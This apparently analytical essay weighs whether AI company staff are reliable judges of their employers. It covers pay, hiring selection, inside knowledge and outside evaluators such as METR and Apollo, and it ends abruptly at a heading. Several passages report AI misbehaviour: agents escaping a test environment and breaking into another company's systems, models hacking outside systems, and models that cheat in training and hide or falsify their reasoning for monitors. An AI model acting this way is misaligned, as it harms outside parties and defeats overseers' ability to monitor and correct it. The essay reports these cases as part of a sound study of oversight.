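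Selection can weaken an employee's endorsement as evidence as much as bias can. Suppose the unpaid judges from the earlier calculation, who would endorse a net-positive company 80% of the time and a harmful one 30% of the time, join at the same rates as before: 40% of those who endorse the company and 5% of those who don't. The staff would then be 97% favourable if the company was net positive and 77% favourable if it was harmful. A listener who was 50% confident that the company was net positive, and then heard a randomly chosen employee endorse it, should move to 56%. This matches the result for the hypothetical paid employee whose stake had distorted her judgement.

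But suppose that the listener had asked an old friend, one of the 1,000 engineers, before she applied anywhere. Her endorsement should move him to 73%, and he needn't revise that when she later takes a job at the company, because she is as good a judge as she was before. The random employee's endorsement told him less because he found her at the company, where he would mostly meet people who approve.

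The remedies differ too. If he is worried about selection, he should ask people who turned the company down. In this example he could learn a lot just from the share of the 1,000 engineers who joined, which would be 33% if the company was net positive and 16% if it was not, although real acceptance rates also depend on pay. If he is worried about belief change, finding out what the employee thought before she had anything to gain will help more than asking more people.

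### When the belief came before the job

An employee who held her belief before she had a stake in it has a good answer to the simplest version of "you're paid to believe that", but she can overstate how strong that answer is.

The belief someone held before taking the job may differ from the one in question. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces Dario Amodei's worries about superintelligence to a debate in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei's belief in the danger therefore can't have come from owning Anthropic shares, but his belief that Anthropic reduces the danger must be more recent.

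A person may also have a stake before taking the job. A doctoral student who hopes to work at a particular company, and whose friends already do, has something to lose by deciding that it does harm. Her opinion when she applies is less exposed to self-interest than her opinion after three years of vesting equity, but more exposed than one she held before the company interested her.

A salary can also preserve a belief it didn't produce. Suppose bad news comes out that would change the minds of a fifth of the company's supporters if they worked elsewhere. Of the 200 supporters on its staff, 40 should then change their minds. If only 10 do, approval among staff falls from 89% to 84% instead of to 71%. The other 30 now approve of the company because they work there, even though they all approved of it before they joined and none became more favourable afterwards.

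So it matters when an employee last had a reason to reconsider. If she decided in 2022 that Anthropic was net positive, her judgment was as good as any outsider's, given what people knew then. But that doesn't show that she was as reliable in judging the company's later decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

### Hiring for the mission

Anthropic looks for people who share its aims. All its candidates go through a culture interview, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has said it has held one "since day one". Even candidates for back-office roles had one, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). A hiring manager texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was a bit of an "are you ready for the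 cult" interview.

One applicant told Mills that the interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions, not a fixed script, and other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Mills's sources disagree about when interviewers began asking the question about shares. Two former employees said it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025. One poster wrote that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

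The question tests how much a candidate cares about money compared with safety, not whether she thinks the company does more good than harm. The protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters would welcome it if the company gave up AI and its shares became worthless. If candidates answered sincerely, the question might even bring in people more willing than most to admit that the company should stop. The company's careers page, which describes the mission as "what we're all here for", does more to select for people who approve of the company.

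Candidates have strong reasons not to answer sincerely. Some pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, as Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026), and a coach can presumably guess which answer the interviewer wants. The interview would then partly select people who are good at sounding committed. Preparing to sound committed might also make some candidates more committed, as preparing for a debate did for the debaters Schwardmann and colleagues studied. In that case hiring interviews would change beliefs as well as select for them, and researchers who began questioning employees on their first day at work would miss the change.

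The strength of this selection has probably changed. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Former employees told her that the company has at times struggled to keep its original culture as it has grown. According to Mills's source, Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

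Anthropic's early employees knew the arguments about AI risk unusually well, which is a reason to take their opinion seriously. But many of the company's fiercest critics came from the same community. Members who found the case for the company convincing could join it, and the rest could criticize it from outside, which would leave each group more united than the community had been.

Newer employees may be more useful for detecting whether the job changes beliefs. If people who joined in 2026 mainly for the money are as convinced of the mission two years later as the first hundred employees were, selection will be a poor explanation of their belief.

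Amodei wrote in November that many of the thousands of people Anthropic had recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). If so, many employees thought well of at least one of the company's practices before they owned any of its shares. But they gave him this explanation after accepting his offer, and a new employee is more likely to tell the chief executive that she joined because of a safety policy than because of the pay.

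### Doubters who refuse, leave or keep quiet

A survey of an AI company's staff misses qualified engineers who turned down a job there because they think the company does harm, as well as employees who left for that reason. When seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, their departure left OpenAI with a staff that was, on average, slightly more favourable to it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and started a nonprofit that warns about AI. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Alexander says there have been dozens of similar departures.

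At a company of Anthropic's present size, the departures that make the news hardly affect the approval rate among staff. If 50 doubters resigned from a staff of 5,300 that was 89% favourable, approval would rise by less than one percentage point. Refusals to join could matter much more, because there may be many of them (in the example, 475 doubters never joined) and almost nobody announces one.

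Selection and pressure can also affect the same person. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Vendrov recalls hesitating in 2022 between Anthropic and a two-month contract at OpenAI. He thinks he made up his mind when a co-founder told him that serious people in Washington trusted him. A recruiter then asked whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, and he couldn't quite tell whether the offer depended on his saying yes.

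By November he doubted that the company's approach to making AI safe would work on more powerful models. He told himself that his colleagues were brilliant and that he was too fond of his own grand theories. "I swallow my doubts," he writes. In December he felt that the company was not doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments. He wrote little down at the time and warns that his account overrepresents emotionally intense moments.

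It isn't clear what Vendrov would have told a pollster that December, because his colleagues had out-argued him without convincing him. He also remembers someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about AI destroying humanity. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the subject changed. So not everyone had joined for the mission, and people who hadn't could learn that it was easier not to mention it.

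### What surveys of AI researchers show

If working for a company affects what people believe, or if belief affects where they work, company researchers should hold different beliefs from academics. The clearest comparison is in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), for which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had presented or published at AI conferences. Among those working at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those working at private companies.

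Most of the difference seems to be about companies in particular, rather than company researchers being more trusting in general. When the survey asked about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, 56% of university experts and 48% of company experts had little or no confidence. That is a gap of 8 points, compared with 21 when it asked about companies.

Either explanation could account for the difference between company and university experts. Suppose everyone had started with the same opinions as the university experts. Selection alone would produce the company figure if experts without serious doubts about companies were about 2.3 times as likely as the others to work for one. Belief change alone would produce it if 35% of the doubters who went to work for a company lost their doubts. Both numbers are plausible, and both processes may have contributed. Company experts may also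 know more about how companies behave.

Other features of the survey also make the gap only a rough guide to opinion at frontier AI companies. Pew obtained answers from only 12% of the people on its list and did not weight them. Its private-company experts could work for any business, including one that merely uses AI. The question also asked about American companies in general, so an Anthropic employee who thinks her own company careful and its competitors reckless might say she has little confidence, and she would count as a sceptic despite her loyalty. Still, if salaries prevented people from understanding the problem, we would expect fewer than 39% of the private-company experts to express doubt.

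In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Industry engineers and researchers averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Only about 18 respondents were from industry, so the gap between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be due to chance, even though there were only about ten safety researchers.

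Most of those safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety. They had presumably applied because they were already worried, so selection is the obvious explanation for much of the gap. The gap also suggests that what people work on may be a better guide to their views than whether a company pays them. An average for the whole staff of an AI company could hide a large difference between the people who test its models for danger and the people who sell them.

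The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes a skewed sample less likely, although people with strong feelings about AI could still have been keener to answer. A further 1,580 people took part in 2024. According to Alexander, most of them were university researchers without ties to a company. More than half put the risk of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

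Alexander concludes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have never worked at one. The survey shows that the worry is widespread outside the companies, but the figures he gives combine all the respondents, so they can't be used to compare company researchers with academics. The figures are also about the danger of AI. An employee and a critic may agree completely about that danger but disagree about whether the employee's company reduces it.

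More recent research has included very few people from frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts, of whom only nine said they worked at one. There appears to be no published poll of staff at any of these companies on whether they think their employer is net positive. Even the premise that most of them think so is based on interviews, essays and the fact that they work there.

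### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions several times, starting before they had much to gain. The main question could be how likely it is that the world will go better with a given company than without it. Each person should answer it for several companies, so that researchers can see whether her opinion of her own employer changes more than her opinion of the others. A university should hold the answers and never show them to an employer. The important times to ask are:

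- before any company has made the person an offer, and ideally before she applies;
- a year after she joins;
- shortly before and shortly after a large block of her shares vests;
- a year after she leaves.

The researchers would also survey people who declined an offer, at the same times as those who joined. Suppose those who later join start out 75% confident, on average, that the company is net positive, and those who later decline start out at 45%. That 30-point gap existed before anyone had the job, so the job didn't cause it. A year later, the joiners are at 83% and the decliners at 43%. The news that year would have reached both groups, so the extra ten-point gap needs another explanation. Eight of the ten points come from the joiners becoming more confident.

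The other two points might come from the decliners, who would like to think they were right to turn down so much money. So the study should also follow applicants whom the company narrowly rejected. They wanted the job and nearly got it, so they resemble the joiners more closely, though some will resent the company. If the joiners became more favourable and the other two groups changed little, the job would be the most likely cause.

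An employee whose opinion of her company changes after she joins may have learned something true. Comparing her confidence shortly before and after a vesting date would help show whether her shares also influenced her, because she learns little new about the company in those weeks, while the amount she would forfeit by resigning drops sharply. If her confidence drops too, the unvested shares were probably supporting it. If it doesn't change, the shares might never have mattered, or her opinion might have become a habit, like those of the Canadian financial advisers who kept their expensive funds after leaving the industry. Anthropic's employees will reach a comparable date in the spring, when many of them can first sell most of their shares.

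The opinions people hold after leaving a company are the hardest to interpret, because people who lose faith in it are more likely to leave. The researchers should look separately at people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job in another city. If these people also became more critical after leaving, something about working there had probably held back their doubts.

If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 100 joiners and 100 decliners would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the groups. Detecting a five-point difference with the same probability would take about 400 of each.

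Finding them is harder. Pew began with a list of 8,377 people. If 3% of such a list took jobs at frontier AI companies over the next two years and 12% of those had agreed to take part, the study would have about 30 joiners. Recruiting would be much easier if the companies let an independent team invite everyone who applied. Applicants might suspect that a frank answer could lose them the job, so the team would need to explain clearly that the company would never see their answers.

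Researchers have already done parts of this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of AI researchers who had answered an earlier one. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collect monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. They could add a question about the companies to their next monthly survey. Even 20 panel members changing employers in the relevant direction would be too few to settle anything, but they would provide the first before-and-after figures.

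A cheaper method, which needs nobody's permission, is to compare what AI researchers wrote about these companies before and after joining them. Many discussed the companies online before working for them, as Carlsmith did. Someone could remove the names and dates from the passages and ask readers to rate how favourable each one is. The sample would lean towards people who like arguing in public, and employees may be more careful about what they publish than applicants are. But the old posts would show what people said before taking the job without relying on their memories, which may have changed since.

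## Does inside information outweigh inside bias?

An employee of an AI company may be biased in its favour and still be a better guide to it than an unbiased stranger, because she knows more. Statisticians compare judges like these by their expected squared error. They take how far each estimate falls from the truth, square it, and average the results. The error has two components:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

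Bias is how far off a judge's estimates are on average. Variance is the square of their spread, or standard deviation.

Suppose an employee and an outsider each estimate by how many percentage points a company reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The employee knows a lot, so her estimates have a standard deviation of only 1 point, but on average they are 2 points too favourable. Her expected squared error is 2² + 1², or 5. The outsider has no bias, but he relies on news reports and his estimates have a standard deviation of 3 points, so his expected squared error is 3², or 9. The employee is the better guide unless her bias exceeds about 2.8 points.

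Asking more employees reduces the spread but not a bias they all share. The average of a hundred such employees has an error of 4.01, while the average of three outsiders has an error of 3 if their mistakes are unrelated. Outsiders' mistakes are often related, because they read the same articles and lack the same facts. If 5 of the outsider's 9 points came from shared mistakes, adding more outsiders could never get the error below 5.

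A listener can combine one employee's estimate with one outsider's, and the employee's is worth hearing even when it is less accurate than the outsider's. If he averages the two, the error is 3.5 when the employee's bias is 2 points. When her bias is 3, the error is 4.75, about half what either estimate would have alone.

Squared error measures how far off an estimate is, not whether it gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose the company changes the risk by only one point, with either direction equally likely. If both people's estimates follow bell curves, the employee with a bias of 2 will be right about whether the company is net positive 58% of the time, and the outsider 63%. If the company raises the risk by one point, she will say it does good 84% of the time. If the company instead changes the risk by three points, again in either direction, she will be right 92% of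 the time and he will be right 84%. Her knowledge outweighs her bias when the company's effect is large, but not when its good and harm nearly cancel.

### What can each of them see?

An employee doesn't have inside information about everything that makes a company net positive or net negative. The table breaks the question into parts.

| Part of the question | What an employee can see | What an outsider can see | Who is better placed |
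|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the newest models are | Unreleased models and full test results | Published reports, and models after release | Employees who work on the models |
| How carefully the company works | Which checks people skip when a deadline is near | Written policies, and incidents that become public | Employees |
| How the leaders behave | Meetings, and the reasons leaders give staff | Public statements, and which promises they kept | Employees, if leaders are candid with them |
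| How much the company speeds up the race | Its own plans | Release dates, spending and rivals' reactions | Nearly even |
| How it influences laws | Little, outside the policy team | Bills, letters and lobbying | Nearly even |
| What rivals would have done without it | Very little | Very little | Neither; the rivals' own staff know most |

The employee's advantage is largest for unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside is not enough, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo is a testing organisation that wants inside access for itself, but the Hugging Face hack is a good example of the problem. OpenAI agents escaped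 from a test environment and broke into another company's systems, much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

Outsiders know nearly as much about a company's public conduct as its employees do. Mowshowitz sets Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic beside the costly acts that Amodei listed in reply. Calvin's complaints include deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei's list includes support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Almost everything on both lists is public. Amodei calls the computing deals ordinary business and agrees that the company could have handled the draft bill better, so the two men mostly disagree about how much each item matters. An employee might know more about the company's motives, but motives are only part of what makes an act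 good or bad for the world.

An AI company employee knows least about what would have happened without her company. In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think their own company would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. If two companies would each replace the other, the employees of at most one can be right about this.

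An employee's knowledge of some parts of a question can help only so much if she is ignorant of the others. Suppose a company's effect is the benefit of its safety work minus the harm of speeding up the race. The outsider's estimates have a standard deviation of 2 points for the benefit and 3 for the harm, so his variance is 4 + 9, or 13. The employee's standard deviation is only 0.5 for the benefit but still 3 for the harm, so her variance is 0.25 + 9, or 9.25. A bias of 2 points would add its square, 4, bringing her mean squared error to 13.25, slightly above the outsider's 13.

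So it is better to ask her about each part separately than to ask her to judge the company as a whole. A listener can then rely on what she says about the safety work without giving special weight to her opinion of the race.

### Carlsmith's argument for Anthropic

Carlsmith set out his argument that Anthropic is net positive in expectation shortly before he started work there, so he was still judging the company mostly from outside, although he had already accepted the job. The argument needs four claims:

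- A company at the frontier can do some valuable things, such as safety research on the newest models, that other organisations can't do as well. Outsiders can judge this for themselves.
- Anthropic is unusually likely to do those things. This depends heavily on its leaders' character and how they would act under pressure, so inside knowledge should help.
- The harm to set against this is only what Anthropic adds to the race, to the speed of progress and to risky development, because other companies would continue without it. Knowledge of the rivals matters more here than knowledge of Anthropic.
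- The good outweighs that harm. Nobody inside or outside the company has a measurement of this.

Carlsmith calls this his "first-pass view" and has doubts about most of it. He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice, despite the commercial pressure to continue. He also thinks the company has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face this directly.

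Carlsmith believes the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else would build it anyway. But he warns that people can misuse this justification, for instance when they really just want to be part of the action. He also considers the objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best for itself by racing, although all would be better off if none did. On this view, Anthropic should do what it would want every company to do, and stop. He replies that some competitors' stated beliefs and intentions suggest they would keep racing whatever anyone else did.

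That reply depends on what competitors say in public, and it could go out of date. If a rival became willing to slow down, Anthropic's employees might be late to notice, as Zarkesh thought he had been.

Working at Anthropic should teach Carlsmith a lot about whether the company is likely to act well, but much less about the other three claims. If he becomes far more confident in the whole argument after a year there, he should be able to point to things he has learned about the company's conduct. If he is more confident mainly because he has become more pessimistic about its rivals, his job has given him little evidence for that pessimism.

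### Could an employee tell if the mission had gone?

Inside knowledge of a company's leaders is problematic because much of it comes from the leaders themselves. In November 2025, Samin published a post on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. One commenter, who had spent hours discussing the draft with him, proposed a different argument based on the same incidents, which included an apparent breach of an expected commitment not to push the frontier of AI, misleading statements about a proposed AI law, and the acceptance of investment from Gulf states.

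The commenter supposed that Anthropic had given its staff a sensible explanation for each of these, and described two worlds in which that would happen. In one, the leaders are still pursuing the mission and the explanations are true. In the other, the leaders no longer reliably pursue it and use persuasion and their control of information to convince employees that everything was for the mission. A well-meaning employee could hear the same explanations in both worlds. Samin said this was not his argument and did not endorse most of it.

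It is still a strong argument. Suppose an employee starts out 50% confident that her leaders have kept to the mission. She then hears of an incident that would be twice as likely if they hadn't, so her confidence should fall to 33%. Her leaders give an explanation that convinces her. Suppose it had a 95% chance of convincing her if they have kept to the mission and a 90% chance if they haven't. Her confidence should then recover only to about 35%. If she returns to 50%, she has given the explanation far too much weight.

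An Anthropic employee replied that it was extremely implausible that the leaders were coordinating to deceive staff while really pursuing profit. One reason was that a conspiracy would be very hard to maintain in a company full of the kind of people who quit OpenAI in protest over such conduct. The employee thought people should watch for more ordinary problems. Leaders with good intentions could have biased beliefs about what the mission requires, or report events selectively in self-serving ways without feeling that they were deceiving anyone. Less committed employees could do harm without enough supervision, and people could fail to think through a decision's consequences. Samin said this list was closer to his view than the commenter's two worlds.

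The reply is convincing as an argument against conspiracy, because it would be risky to lie to dozens of people who have already left one company over safety. But those people offer much less protection against a sincere mistake, because there is no secret for them to expose. If a leader believes a biased account of why the company broke a commitment, she will probably tell it persuasively, and her colleagues will find nothing hidden when they look.

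The reply's author also suggested asking which people at the company will carry out a project competently and with the mission in mind, what persistent biases a given part of the organisation has, and whether its failures are large enough to make one's contribution harmful. An employee can answer some of these questions from her own work, without relying on what her leaders tell her.

Another participant, who disclosed having about two thirds of their wealth in OpenAI shares, thought Samin had interpreted the evidence uncharitably. They argued that outsiders underestimate how many things the leaders of AI companies must handle at once, and how easily a broadly trustworthy leader can get a few of them wrong. To say that Anthropic is as focused on selling products as OpenAI, for example, one would need to know how each company divides its staff, computing power and executives' time. An employee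 could find some of these figures for her own company. They are better evidence than an explanation, because a company that had given up its mission would have to spend money to produce the same numbers.

Before her leaders make a decision, she can also write down what she expects them to do in each world. If she predicts that leaders who had kept to the mission would delay a model after a bad test result, and her leaders release it on schedule, she should remember that prediction when she hears their reasons.

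Explanations that people accept at the time can also fail later. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the best explanation for incidents in which Claude hacked outside systems was a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, so anyone inside or outside the company who had thought it settled the matter had to reconsider.

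### Reviewers who get inside access

An outside reviewer with an employee's access and no stake in the company would be the ideal judge. In the first example, someone with the employee's spread of 1 and the outsider's lack of bias would have an error of 1. The company's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but they can't replace such a reviewer, for a reason Amodei acknowledged in September: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026) quotes the remark in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* to argue that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

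METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, did much of the early work. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided all of METR's non-public evidence, which consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR had more evidence than other outsiders, but Anthropic still chose much of what it saw.

METR (2026) used such evidence to criticise part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. One weakness was a survey about how people used Anthropic's models. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions, and noted its earlier findings that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. The risk may still have been low, but the review showed readers that the published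 argument was weak.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

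METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could also give it. Readers have to rely on METR, which saw the evidence and published a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

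METR also found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. So even full access leaves a reviewer with some uncertainty.

#### Who pays the reviewers?

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Donations fund METR, and in August 2026 it announced new commitments of about $71 million over six months. It therefore depends on Anthropic for cooperation rather than money. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its smaller judgement calls and the design of the exercise, including an option for companies to withdraw silently, but it stands by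 its conclusions.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

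This objection is serious because the advisers in Moore and colleagues' study favoured their clients even when they had no financial reason to. But if these friendships controlled METR's findings, METR probably wouldn't have said publicly that Anthropic's risk report fell short. More likely, reviewers with friends at a company are slower to suspect its leaders of bad faith. If so, their measurements of a model deserve more trust than their impressions of those leaders.

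Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises the old problem of a client paying its own auditor. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture's evaluators will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

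A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of one client, but the team whose work Anthropic funds may be less secure, and its members will write the findings. Much of this pressure would be removed if every AI company paid into a common fund and none could withdraw after a bad report.

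On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

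Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. But it also makes things that only the staff know harder to report, such as whether people feel able to delay a release, since this may not appear in any document.

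Even an excellent review would settle only part of the dispute. The assessors study models, monitoring and safety practice, which employees know much more about than outsiders do. But they do not study how rivals would behave if Anthropic or OpenAI closed, so a critic could accept a favourable review in full and still believe that the company makes the AI race more dangerous.

### Insiders who disagree

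Employees disagree despite their inside information. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

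Her sources described models that cheat in training to earn higher scores, and hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from the products on sale. Employees who knew the implications of releasing these models also told her they feared executives would put profit before safety. Several at frontier companies thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

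The companies replied that they were prepared to slow down. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, as it did when it delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

Two dozen sources can't show how common these fears are. Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees, and the worried ones have more reason to talk to a journalist. Some of Mills's sources worked outside the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) presents the dispute as one between rank-and-file employees and their bosses, but Mills also describes employees disagreeing with one another.

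The report is still good evidence that shares and colleagues' influence haven't led everyone at these companies to the same opinion. It is also a reason not to assume that insiders' estimates have a small spread. If people who have seen the same unreleased models disagree about whether anyone should train another, each of them is a less precise guide than the employee with a spread of 1. With a bias of 2 points and a spread of 2.5, her error would be 10.25, slightly worse than the outsider's 9.

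An OpenAI employee gave a mundane explanation on LessWrong for why colleagues who see each other daily don't resolve such disagreements. The employee wrote that most people treat a job as a job and care more about their families, their pay and whether they like their co-workers than about where the technology is heading. The employee added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, so newcomers from Google or Amazon brought those companies' cultures with them and tended to stick together. If this is right, many employees have inside information that they have never used to judge their company, and they may draw on very little of it even when they answer confidently.

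The disagreement Mills describes is mainly about whether the models can be controlled and whether executives will act responsibly. An employee could doubt both and still think her company does more good than harm, because she expects its rivals to be worse. Her doubts deserve considerable weight, since she has seen the models and worked under the executives. But unless she has also worked for a rival, her opinion of the rivals deserves no more weight than a well-informed outsider's.

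## Does asking "would I think this if I were paid differently?" help?

Outside reviewers can test a company's models, but they can't find out whether an employee's pay has influenced her opinion of the company. She can try to find out herself by asking, "Would I conclude this if I were paid differently?" This counterfactual pay test compares her present confidence in a belief with the confidence she would have if her pay changed but her evidence and her care in weighing it stayed the same. If she is 80% confident that her company does more good than harm and would be 70% confident with no stake, her pay accounts for ten percentage points of her confidence.

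"Paid differently" can mean several things:

| Question | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Would I think this if I did the same job unpaid? | Her salary and shares disappear | Her colleagues, status and inside knowledge |
| Would I think this if I could earn as much elsewhere? | Leaving no longer costs her money | Her income, and the friends she would miss |
| Would I think this if someone paid me to think the opposite? | The money rewards the other answer | Everything else |

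An engineer at an AI company will find it hard to imagine doing her job unpaid. Hardly anyone would do such demanding work for nothing, so she will probably picture either a volunteer more devoted than she is or a life in which she works somewhere else. She would do better to imagine that her shares all vested this morning, that she has sold them, and that the company will pay her salary until she retires whether or not she stays.

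A job offer with equal pay can be a real test. If an employer outside the AI industry offers to match an AI company employee's salary and replace the unvested shares she would forfeit, she has to decide whether to leave. She learns less from a rival AI company's offer, because she would still have a financial reason to believe that building frontier AI is permissible.

The question is most demanding when she imagines being paid for the opposite view. Suppose a foundation offered her $16 million, about what the average Anthropic employee held in unvested stock units when trading began, to spend a year making the best honest case that her company does harm. Would she still be 80% confident at the end? She should hesitate to say yes, because even 15 minutes' preparation moved Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters a little towards the side they had drawn. But this version also exaggerates the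 effect of her present pay. Debate judges with no side gave estimates between those of the two teams, so if she thinks the foundation's money would take her from 80% to 60%, her opinion with no stake is probably nearer 70%.

### Why a sincere "yes" proves little

If a person's pay has biased her judgement, she will use that same judgement to answer the question. The buyers' advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment faced nearly the same question and admitted to only about 3% of their error.

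The advisers' mistake is common. People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, including the tendency to let self-interest influence judgements about the greater good. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. The students might have thought themselves cleverer than the average American, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students also rated themselves as less susceptible, though the gap was smaller, at 5.05 against 5.85.

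The second class did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to be better at public speaking. People notice when they have put off an essay or when their hands shake during a speech, but a biased judgement feels the same to them as a sound one.

In another of these studies, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. Pronin and colleagues then told them that 70–80% of people overrate themselves in this way, and asked how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said the measures would rate them lower than they had rated themselves, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some were no doubt right, since many people are better than average at something, but there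 were far too many for all of them to be right.

*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) attributes the bias blind spot partly to the way people look inward for evidence of bias, although bias tends to operate outside awareness. An employee who searches her thoughts for greed may find only concern about AI, and sincerely conclude that money does not influence her beliefs.

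A rough calculation shows that her "yes" is only weak evidence that pay has not influenced her. Suppose half of a company's employees have let their pay influence their opinion of it. Assume that 24% of them would admit this, using the figure from the Stanford study, and that 5% of the others wrongly suspect themselves. An employee who answers "yes, I would still think this" then has a 44% chance of having been influenced, down from 50%. If she answers "no", the chance rises to 83%.

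Even if an AI company employee correctly answers "yes", she rules out only her pay as the source of her belief. It could still come from her friendships at work or her wish to have spent her twenties on something worthwhile, both of which she would keep if her salary changed. The belief could also be false for reasons unrelated to any stake. If the case for her company depends on a mistaken assumption about what rivals would do, she could be wrong at any salary.

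### What does a "no" show?

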